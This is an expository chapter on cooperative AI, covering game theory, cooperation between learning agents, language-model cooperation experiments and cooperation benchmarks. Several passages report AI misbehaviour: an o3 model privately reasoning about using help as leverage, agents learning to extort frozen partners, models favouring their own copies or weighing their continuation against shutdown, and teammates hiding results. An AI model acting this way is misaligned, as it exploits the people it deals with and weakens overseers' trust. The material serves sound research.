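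The coding experiments paired copies of one model working for one owner, so they are weaker evidence about cooperation between strangers than their results suggest. Davidson and colleagues did test mixed pairs, and found that different models disagreed more often than copies did. The methods that helped coding agents most, such as appointing a lead or enforcing rules, also depend on an owner who can impose them. If the agents had different owners, those owners would first have to agree on who leads and whose rules apply, and they may not want the same thing.

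## Cooperating when interests conflict

Agents with different owners may know exactly how to work together and still fail to do it, because each owner gains by leaving the effort to the others. This is the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Talking first doesn't help, because either player can freely promise to cooperate and still do better by defecting.

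### Repeated meetings

Repeated meetings can make cooperation pay, and the condition for this comes from adding up the payoffs. If the players meet again with probability *d* after every round, a steady payoff of *x* per round is worth *x* + *xd* + *xd*² + …, which adds up to *x*/(1 − *d*). Against a partner who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, a strategy called grim trigger, cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when

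3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. A defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the players will meet at least once more on average.

Cooperation depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they knew it was the tenth, both would defect in that round, since nobody could punish them afterwards. Because both would defect in the tenth round whatever happened before it, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

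Repetition can also sustain much worse arrangements, such as constant defection or a lopsided deal. Suppose that *d* is 0.9, that Bob always cooperates, and that Ann defects in every third round. If either departs from this pattern, both defect for good. Ann averages about 3.7 a round and Bob about 2. Bob keeps to the deal because if he defected, he would get only 1 in every later round. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that when players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern that gives each of them more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on a good equilibrium, as in the stag hunt.

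Grim trigger is also fragile. If each player presses the wrong button in 1% of rounds, only 37% of pairs will get through 50 rounds without a slip, and one slip ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, is more forgiving. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents estimated a partner's intended move from its actual move. This helped with partners who returned cooperation, but when both agents made such estimates and slips were common, their errors reinforced each other and cooperation broke down.

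### Making cooperation pay

When two players are unlikely to meet again, other arrangements, such as reputation, can still make defection less rewarding. Strangers can punish a defector if enough of them know the player's record. But a record can be hard to interpret. Suppose that Ann defects against a known cheat. If her next partner sees only that she defected, he may take her for a cheat and punish her. He could avoid this mistake by checking whom she was playing and what that player had done before, but then he has much more to read.

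Commitment binds a player in advance. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. If they can't coordinate, one equilibrium is for each to decide by tossing a coin. Each then gets an average payoff of 0.75, and they crash a quarter of the time. Now suppose one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, which is both a commitment and a threat. The other gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so the other swerves and nobody crashes. The combined payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, but the driver who committed gets all of the gain, and the other gets less than they would by tossing coins.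 If both lock their wheels, they crash.

A conditional commitment divides the gain more evenly. If one driver could credibly promise to swerve exactly when the other does, the other driver would get 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so both would swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player promises to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the promise to cooperate were unconditional, the other player would do better by defecting, which yields 5.

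A contract can change the payoffs. Suppose two players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that partner 2.5. If only one defects, both then get 2.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, because it earns 3 instead of 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector. Both players have to accept the contract, and someone has to observe what they do and enforce the payment. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares such arrangements, cites a proof by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that payments each player promises separately will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

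A mediator is a third party that players can ask to act for them. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the delegating player if only one does. A player whose partner has delegated gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. A player whose partner has not delegated does as well by delegating as by defecting directly. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone and is sometimes better.

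Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, detailed reputations, mediators and contracts can each support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of playing again. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in every case. With the mediator, for example, if one player refuses to delegate and defects, the other gets 1 whether or not it delegates, so neither gains by delegating first.

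Larger groups can use an institution that rewards and punishes their members. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a version of the public goods game. Each of seven agents gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each token returns only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Everyone gets 32 tokens if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes, but an agent ends up with about 15.4 more tokens by contributing nothing than by contributing all 20.

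In their version, agents that join a sanctioning group can spend one token to take three from another member. If the other six each spend one token on an agent that gave nothing, it loses 18, more than it saved. But each of the six would prefer to leave the punishing to the other five.

### How learning agents reach or miss cooperation

Agents that learn by trial and error often fail to reach the cooperative equilibria of a repeated game. Early in training, a partner's moves are close to random and don't depend much on what the agent does. Against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless, cooperating yields an average payoff of 1.5 and defecting yields 3. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and once they do, neither gains by changing alone.

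In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed that independent learners usually reach this outcome even in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their alternative, LOLA, started a line of work called opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour affects what its partner will learn. Let θ¹ be the numbers that determine the first agent's policy and V¹ its expected return, with θ² and V² for its partner. An independent learner changes θ¹ in whichever direction raises V¹, treating θ² as fixed. A LOLA agent considers what V¹ will be after the partner's next learning step:

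change in θ¹ = δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²

Here δ and η set the sizes of the two agents' learning steps, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ¹ and θ². The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V² measures how the agent's policy alters the direction of the partner's learning, and ∇₂V¹ measures how changes in the partner's policy affect the agent's return. An agent that returns cooperation and punishes defection gives its partner a reason to learn to cooperate, and the second term pushes the agent toward such a policy. Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat.

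LOLA needs its partner's policy parameters, or an estimate of them, and assumes the partner is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, since each tries to shape the other while assuming it is not being shaped in return. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, simplified the approach by training agents on long histories that contain evidence of how their partners learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), researchers made one of two language-model agents a shaper, which influenced what the other learned through their interaction alone. They tested shaping both to exploit a partner and to encourage cooperation.

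Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, then showed that agents can learn to cooperate through ordinary reinforcement learning if they meet varied partners. Their agents are sequence models, which can adapt to the history of the current episode without changing their weights. Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out from a partner's moves what kind of partner it was.

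Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate. When the researchers told them at the start who their partner was, or trained them only with another learner, they ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues explain the result in steps, and they tested each one:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to identify a partner during the episode and switch to the best reply.
2. That makes the agent exploitable. The researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it, much as Ann did with Bob, by making cooperation its best reply while taking more than half of the joint reward.
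3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating more, and both ended up cooperating.

The agents cooperate because each can exploit the other. This works when both keep learning, but the second step shows that an agent whose learning is frozen can be exploited. A company that deploys a model with fixed weights may be vulnerable in the same way if a rival can train against it, because the model adapts within a conversation but not between conversations. The experiments used small networks and a game with two possible moves, so it remains to be shown whether large language models trained on many tasks would learn to cooperate in the same way.

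### Language models and a shared lake

Language models start with human ideas about fairness and reciprocity, so they might not need to learn cooperation from scratch. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the third catch empties the lake.

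Most of the 15 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, destroyed the resource within a few months. GPT-4o did best, preserving it for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47%. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22% more. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%.

Poor foresight explained part of the failure. Models that did better on separate tests of doing the simulation's arithmetic and predicting what the other agents would do sustained the resource for longer. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount extended survival by four months on average.

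In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, make binding laws for the lake. An agent could propose a law as a short program that changed catch limits, imposed penalties, moved fish between accounts or removed a member. The system tested each proposal, showed voters a preview of its effects, and enforced it in every later round if a majority approved. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. Rehm counted a run as a success if a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if the group had voted members out.

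| Fish supply | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample for five agents | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Enough for four | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws appeared to help when fish were plentiful, although the gain could be due to chance given how many comparisons Rehm made. They did little when fish were scarce. In the harshest setting, five agents need 35 units a round, but the lake eventually yields only 28. The agents often proposed laws that would remove someone. Laws whose preview named the victim made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed.

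Rehm then presented agents with the same law in different forms. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would come in a later crisis. Showing them the full program did not eliminate the difference. A single sentence of framing could also raise an agent's willingness to vote for its own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

Starting with a shared treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a 7-unit shortfall for 14 rounds, raised success in the harshest setting from 2.5% to 27.5%. In 10 of the 11 successful runs, the group kept all five members. Letting the models reason at length before they acted also raised success to 27.5%, but every successful group survived by shrinking. So the same institution can succeed or fail depending on its resources and on what voters see.

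### Whether stronger reasoning helps

In GovSim, the more capable models of 2024 cooperated more successfully. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones. Their agents played 15 rounds of the public goods game without talking. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens to use for them, so each member earned 40 tokens if nobody contributed or punished and 52 if everyone contributed fully.

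| Model | Trained to reason | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 |
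| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 |

People in the original human experiment contributed 18.3. Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one, but this doesn't establish that reasoning was the cause, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI while the ordinary ones came from three developers. At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more, but its payoff fell. It also used more punishment relative to reward, which reduces both sides' payoffs.

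Later results suggest that differences between models matter more than reasoning itself. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 wrote about withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-4.1 mini rarely wrote about either, but it still did badly because it was not competent enough.

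In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma without written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated, however much history they saw. Cooperation can therefore collapse without written reasoning.

The setting also matters. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that language models tended to cooperate over several rounds in a game about sharing network capacity and in one where firms decide how much to produce. In the second game, cooperation means producing less to keep prices high, which benefits the firms but harms their customers. Telling models to pursue their own gain pushes them towards defection. When Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, all but the oldest nearly always defected in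 single rounds, whether or not they reasoned. A better reasoner is probably better at pursuing whatever it takes its goal to be, and an agent that wants only points should defect in a one-off dilemma.

### Which rules work

CoopEval compares rules under that selfish instruction. Tewolde and colleagues used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by slightly undercutting each other. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4o, played in every combination. Under the repetition and reputation rules, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and agents saw the last three rounds. Under the mediator and contract rules, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the group voted for one, and each agent then decided whether to use it.

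The researchers scaled the scores so that 0 is what each player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what each gets if everyone cooperates. They also simulated selection over 1,000 steps, in which models that earn more than average become more common.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
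| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All the rules can support full cooperation in theory, so the differences in their results come from how the models used them. Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group, which left an easy decision. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to use a good mediator. Selection raised the scores partly by making such models rare.

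Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They also cooperated less when further rounds were more likely, which should strengthen the incentive to cooperate. The extra records that let an agent tell punishment from cheating did more harm than good. These results weaken the hope that ratings and records alone will keep agents honest on large marketplaces, where they will seldom meet the same partner twice.

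The high scores for mediators and contracts depend on ideal conditions. The software carried out every contract exactly, saw every action, and could move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such transfers are often impossible outside a game. A real contract to deliver good work also needs someone to judge whether the work was good.

### Changing the agents or changing the rules

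Developers could instead try to build agents that care about others. Suppose an agent gives a weight of λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own. If its partner cooperates, it values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − λ), so it prefers to cooperate when λ is above 0.4. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), simulated agents were also on the borderline at a weight of 0.4, and cooperated nearly as much as possible from 0.5. Giving them a better model of their partner raised cooperation only slightly.

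An agent may also cooperate because it expects a similar agent to choose as it does. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 2, mutual defection gives 1 and lone cooperation gives 0, and that a partner copies the agent's choice with probability *s* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then has an average payoff of 2*s* and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating does at least as well when *s* is 50% or more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that a model of this kind predicted quite well how language models responded when researchers told them how similar their partner was. Gemini models behaved much the same at every level of reasoning effort. The wording mattered more for some other models. When researchers stated how different the partner was, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%.

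Motives for cooperating are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Perrault and Wilder tried to separate them in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026). They told a model that it was one of many instances on a platform, that it paid 10 credits a round for its upkeep, and that the platform would shut it down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose between work packages that differed in how many credits, or how appealing a task, they gave to it and to another instance. They varied how they described the other instance, whether future partners would see the choice, and whether the model's success depended on its average score over many repeated runs.

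GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits to another instance as highly as its own when that instance was described as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. It often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation could gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork, although the descriptions differed only in that word. It gave others more when future partners would see its choices, which suggests it cooperated partly for its reputation. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

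Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly all partners as generously as itself, gave up its own place to keep others running, and hardly changed its behavior when its choices became public. It was less protective of a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. When the researchers told the models that their average score over repeated runs would count, Fable favoured its own copies, while the other two models mostly took more for themselves.

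A reputation system would therefore improve Sol's behaviour but make little difference to Fable's, so the best rules depend on which agents they govern. Perrault and Wilder warn that these dispositions shift with the framing of a task. Given that warning, and because the credits were fictional, Fable may not be as generous when it negotiates with its owner's money.

The case for changing the rules is that generous agents do worse when others are selfish. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its choices in most of the CoopEval games. It scored −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, and selection eliminated it. The ten booking assistants had the same problem, since a user gains by switching to an assistant that serves only that user. Contracts and mediators got agents to cooperate even under instructions to be selfish, and selection then strengthened that cooperation.

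Rules have weaknesses that more considerate agents could make up for. They work only if someone adopts them, and Rehm's agents voted down the laws that would have saved them. They also work only on actions that an outsider can observe, and agents that expect the worst of one another can still end up in the bad equilibrium. Where a platform or a court can see what agents do and enforce an agreement, changing the rules is the better-supported approach. The agents' own dispositions matter most in dealings that nobody can check and in the decision to accept rules.

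## How cooperative intelligence is defined and measured

Researchers need to define and measure cooperative intelligence before they can claim that one agent cooperates better than another. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes it as the skills that promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but says that "further research is required to fully conceptualise and define these skills". Researchers have since proposed more precise definitions, but these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agents.

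### Competing definitions

Dafoe and colleagues split cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. This list is practical because researchers can test each skill separately, but it doesn't establish how much each skill matters or whether an agent that has them all will reach better outcomes. For example, two negotiators may understand each other perfectly and still fail to reach a deal.

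Another approach is to judge agents by their results. An early attempt, *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014), defined cooperative social intelligence as the ability to get the best performance when other agents share the same rewards. This definition covers little beyond games of pure common interest. The paper's more lasting point is that social intelligence is relative, because an agent's performance depends on which other agents are present.

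In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) extend Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence as success in many environments to require success with many kinds of partner as well. They count only goals that an agent reaches through mutual gains, so success through cheating does not qualify. Unlike Legg and Hutter, they have no formula for weighting environments, so an agent's score depends on which situations and partners the testers choose.

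Çelikok and colleagues avoid judging particular outcomes as cooperative and use two mathematical conditions. The first, consistency, concerns regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by sticking to its best single action. If the agent chose *a*ₜ and its partner chose *b*ₜ in round *t*, and *G* is the agent's payoff, then

regret = max over *a* of Σ [*G*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − *G*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)]

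Suppose two drivers, an agent and its partner, meet ten times on a road without rules and each earn a point whenever they keep to the same side. The partner always keeps right. If the agent keeps left twice before switching, it earns 8 points, while always keeping right would have earned 10. Its regret is the difference, 2 points, or 0.2 a round. An agent is consistent if its average regret is low with high probability, whoever its partner is.

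The second condition, compatibility, applies when two members of the same population meet. With high probability, each must do nearly as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both of them. Two hunters who both learn from experience can satisfy the first condition and still settle on hare, since neither would have gained by hunting stag alone, but they fail the second because both would do better in the stag equilibrium. A driver who always keeps left is compatible with others who do the same, but fails the first condition because they never adjust to someone who keeps right.

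These conditions suit coordination problems much better than the prisoner's dilemma. The formula holds the partner's moves fixed, so a player who cooperates with a steady cooperator has a regret of 5 − 3 = 2 a round and fails the regret condition. A player who always defects has no regret. Two such players are also compatible, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. The definition therefore classes two constant defectors as socially intelligent, but not two reliable cooperators. Smith and colleagues' definition would rank the cooperators higher.

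Çelikok and colleagues judge an AI agent by comparing its partner's payoff with what the partner would get in the least favourable of the good equilibria. They expect outcomes that are good for the partner to usually be good for the agent too. But an agent that let everyone exploit it would also score perfectly, so this measure needs to be paired with one that tracks how the agent's own user fares.

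*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) treats cooperative intelligence as a property of groups. It distinguishes intelligence, which mainly belongs to one actor, from the collective intelligence of many simple individuals, such as a swarm. It defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve cooperation in a wide range of contexts. The paper combines these ideas in the term collective cooperative intelligence, the ability of a group of capable decision-makers to act together to improve their common welfare. This definition fits the shared lake well, since the survival of the fish depends on what all five agents do.

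A group's success doesn't show how much credit each member deserves. CooperBench has this limit because it scores pairs of coding agents together. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to divide the credit, the Shapley value, which is based on what each member adds to every possible team. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of agents, since ten agents can already form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one.

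Barfuss and colleagues also want researchers to study how long cooperation takes to appear and how well it survives disturbance. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) addressed the second question by exposing people and GPT-4 agents to the same disruptions and measuring how cooperation failed and recovered. The agents did clearly worse. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the method can distinguish between groups that have the same average score but differ in whether they recover from a setback.

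The best definition of cooperative intelligence depends on who will use it. A company choosing an assistant needs to know what one agent can achieve with the partners it will meet, while a regulator watching a market needs to know how the whole group of agents behaves.

### Melting Pot

Most tests judge agents by how well they do among unfamiliar partners. These tests are modeled on Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for agents that learn by reward, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues presented in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). In one world, players gather berries that stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but each player would rather pick berries than clean the river.

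Leibo and colleagues separate the physical world, which they call the substrate, from the background population, the other players in it. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents never meet the background population before the test. One substrate can yield many tests, because each new background population poses a new problem. The first version of the suite had more than 80 tests, and it has since grown to more than 250.

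Leibo and colleagues use the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Their tests cover both cases. In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the background players, and in visitor mode they are the minority. A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

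The score is the average reward of the agents under test. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse in new social situations than agents trained to maximise their own reward. An agent can apparently learn to serve its own group without learning to deal with strangers.

An agent can also earn a high average reward without cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma with players who always cooperate, a newcomer earns 5 a round by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues suggested also measuring the background players' rewards, as a sign of how newcomers might affect people, but only as a secondary measure.

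This weakness seems to have mattered in the Melting Pot contest, where the organisers tested agents from 23 teams on 51 unseen scenarios. Tešić and colleagues estimated each agent's abilities from its scores, using a statistical model in which an agent becomes more likely to succeed as its abilities exceed those the scenario requires. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, and some lower-scoring agents had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used hard-coded rules written for particular worlds.

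### How Concordia tests an agent

Smith and colleagues adapted this method to language models using Concordia, a simulator in which agents describe their intended actions in words. Another language model, the game master, determines what happens and generates the agents' observations. One setting is a labour dispute in which workers choose each day whether to strike or work. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but each worker earns more that day by working.

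The designers first decide the rules of the setting, then write the background players, whose strategies follow common human patterns such as stubbornness, naive altruism and cooperating only if others do.

Next, Smith and colleagues vary who is in the majority. In a resident test with five workers, four might run the entrant's agent and one might be a background player who refuses to strike. This tests whether cooperation survives a member who undermines it. In a visitor test, the entrant's agent might be alone among four background players. If they have already organised a strike, the agent has to notice this and fit in. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a few individuals with a different strategy can spread through a population.

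For each setting, the designers decide beforehand which strategies count as cooperative. The score is the share of all players who choose one of them, so if four of the five workers strike, it is 0.8. This avoids comparing how much a pay rise is worth to different workers. It also rewards an agent for getting others to cooperate, since striking alone would score only 0.2.

The score is meaningful only in settings where agents must find mutual gains to do well. Smith and colleagues call these settings cooperation-eliciting and describe the whole procedure as an ideal that a real contest can only approximate.

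### The 2024 contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a contest based on this method at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. It had five settings:

| Setting | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Reality show | Discuss strategy, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt |
| Pub coordination | Agree with friends on a pub, though they have different favourites and some pubs close unexpectedly |
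| Haggling | Bargain over fruit prices in a market |
| Labour dispute | Decide whether to join a strike |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages that raiders threaten |

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Teams practised on public versions of the settings, but the organisers judged the agents on 14 unseen scenarios with different places, times and numbers of players. Every entry ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams couldn't win by using a stronger model. Teams could change only the surrounding program, for example by giving the model a better memory or telling it what to consider before acting.

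In practice, the contest scored each agent on its own results, which a language model helped to assign. The organisers argued that this still measured cooperation, because their settings rewarded individuals who cooperated skilfully. The ranking therefore measures cooperation only to the extent that the settings did reward it.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. The organisers then ranked the entries by Elo, the rating system used in chess. First place was 26 points ahead of fifth, which on the usual scale means it would beat fifth place about 54% of the time.

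The top five entries and the baseline then played one another. The first-round leader finished last, behind the baseline, and the entry that had been fourth won. Four ways of combining the results agreed on the top three in the final. In the first round, they had placed the eventual winner anywhere from second to eighth, and an experimental fifth method had placed it thirteenth. A change of partners was enough to move the leading entry to last place, as one would expect if social intelligence is relative. There may therefore be no single ranking of agents by cooperative ability.

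Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it required. Agents' expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best entries from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is roughly what enforcing a norm involves.

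These estimates are rough because there are only five settings. According to the published labels, persuasion matters in every setting except haggling, and following conventions matters only in the reality show, so the effect of a skill is hard to separate from whatever else made those settings difficult. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so their agents may have been fitted to those. Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant text, which makes the contest better evidence about the method than about what language models can do now.

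### The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark

A newer test focuses on how one model behaves when a teammate causes trouble. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models on 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and recorded negotiations. They kept 80 tasks private so that developers could not train for them.

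Each model does every task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and finally in a team where one member creates a problem. Only tasks that the model solved alone count towards its score. This removes the most obvious confusion, since a model that can't do the arithmetic will fail in any team. The number of scored tasks therefore varies by model, from 129 to 238 of the 240, but the researchers estimated that using the same set for every model would change the results little.

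The difficult teammate follows a branching script. Language models label each message it receives, for example as complying or challenging, and the label determines its next line. Code then checks the final result, so the labellers don't decide whether the model passed.

The eight kinds of problem are below, with the average score out of 100 for the five leading closed models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, and Gemini 4 Argon from Google) and for seven models with public weights.

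| Ability | What goes wrong in the team | Leading models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate hides or falsifies a result | 100 | 78 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 96 | 75 |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't see that it matters | 88 | 30 |
| Keeping on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor fault | 83 | 53 |
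| Taking over | A weaker model cheated earlier in the work | 81 | 45 |
| Taking initiative | Something the team needs is nobody's job | 73 | 16 |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45 | 9 |
| Handling conflict | A teammate demands a worse split and threatens to leave | 16 | 25 |

Gemini 4 Argon scored highest overall, with 76.6 at its default setting and 82.2 when it reasoned for longer. Scores differed by up to 11 points between models with nearly the same general capability. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) found the same pattern in planning, where models that performed alike on single-agent tasks often differed markedly on multi-agent ones.

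The leading models did much worse when a teammate created conflict. They found the split worth most to the team every time when they worked alone, in 84% of runs with an ordinary teammate, and in 14% with one who pushed and threatened to walk out. (The score in the table is 16 because a model got half a point for holding firm without reaching the best deal.) They asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs and then accepted the teammate's offer in 81%.

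The 14% makes the models look worse than they were, because the deals they accepted were worth 95% of the best possible total on average. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a 39-point split of camping supplies, then settled for 37 when the other side threatened to leave. Most people would call that a reasonable compromise. People found these negotiations hard too. Of the 13 human pairs whose recorded negotiations Wu and colleagues used, only one had reached the best deal, although they were bargaining for their own points.

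Conflict was the only ability on which more capable models did worse, and longer reasoning lowered their performance further. Opus gave in to the pushy teammate in 90% of runs at its default setting and in 96% when it reasoned for longer. The attention to others that helps a model elsewhere seems to make it more likely to give in to pressure.

The leading models passed 45% of the emotional intelligence tests. Models that failed these tests did so for a different reason, which was that they usually never identified the problem. In one task, a team had to work out who had caused a car crash by combining what each member knew. The leading models always chose the right driver when everyone took part. When a teammate went quiet, the models as a whole chose the right driver in only 20% of runs.

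Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether a high score predicts how much a model adds to other teams. That is the most important thing to find out before using the benchmark to choose teammates. The tasks also mostly concern people on the same side, so the benchmark provides little evidence about agents whose owners have competing interests.

### Who decides what counts as cooperating

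In all these tests, someone has to decide the right answer in advance. In the camping task, the researchers counted the highest combined total as correct, so a model that gave up two points to avoid conflict failed. Another designer might have valued the relationship, and a user who sent the agent to bargain might have cared only about their own share.

The labour dispute shows that the choice can also involve taking sides. Striking counts as cooperation because it benefits the workers, but higher wages cost the boss money. An agent that persuaded everyone to accept a modest offer and go back to work might help all parties but could still score as a failure.

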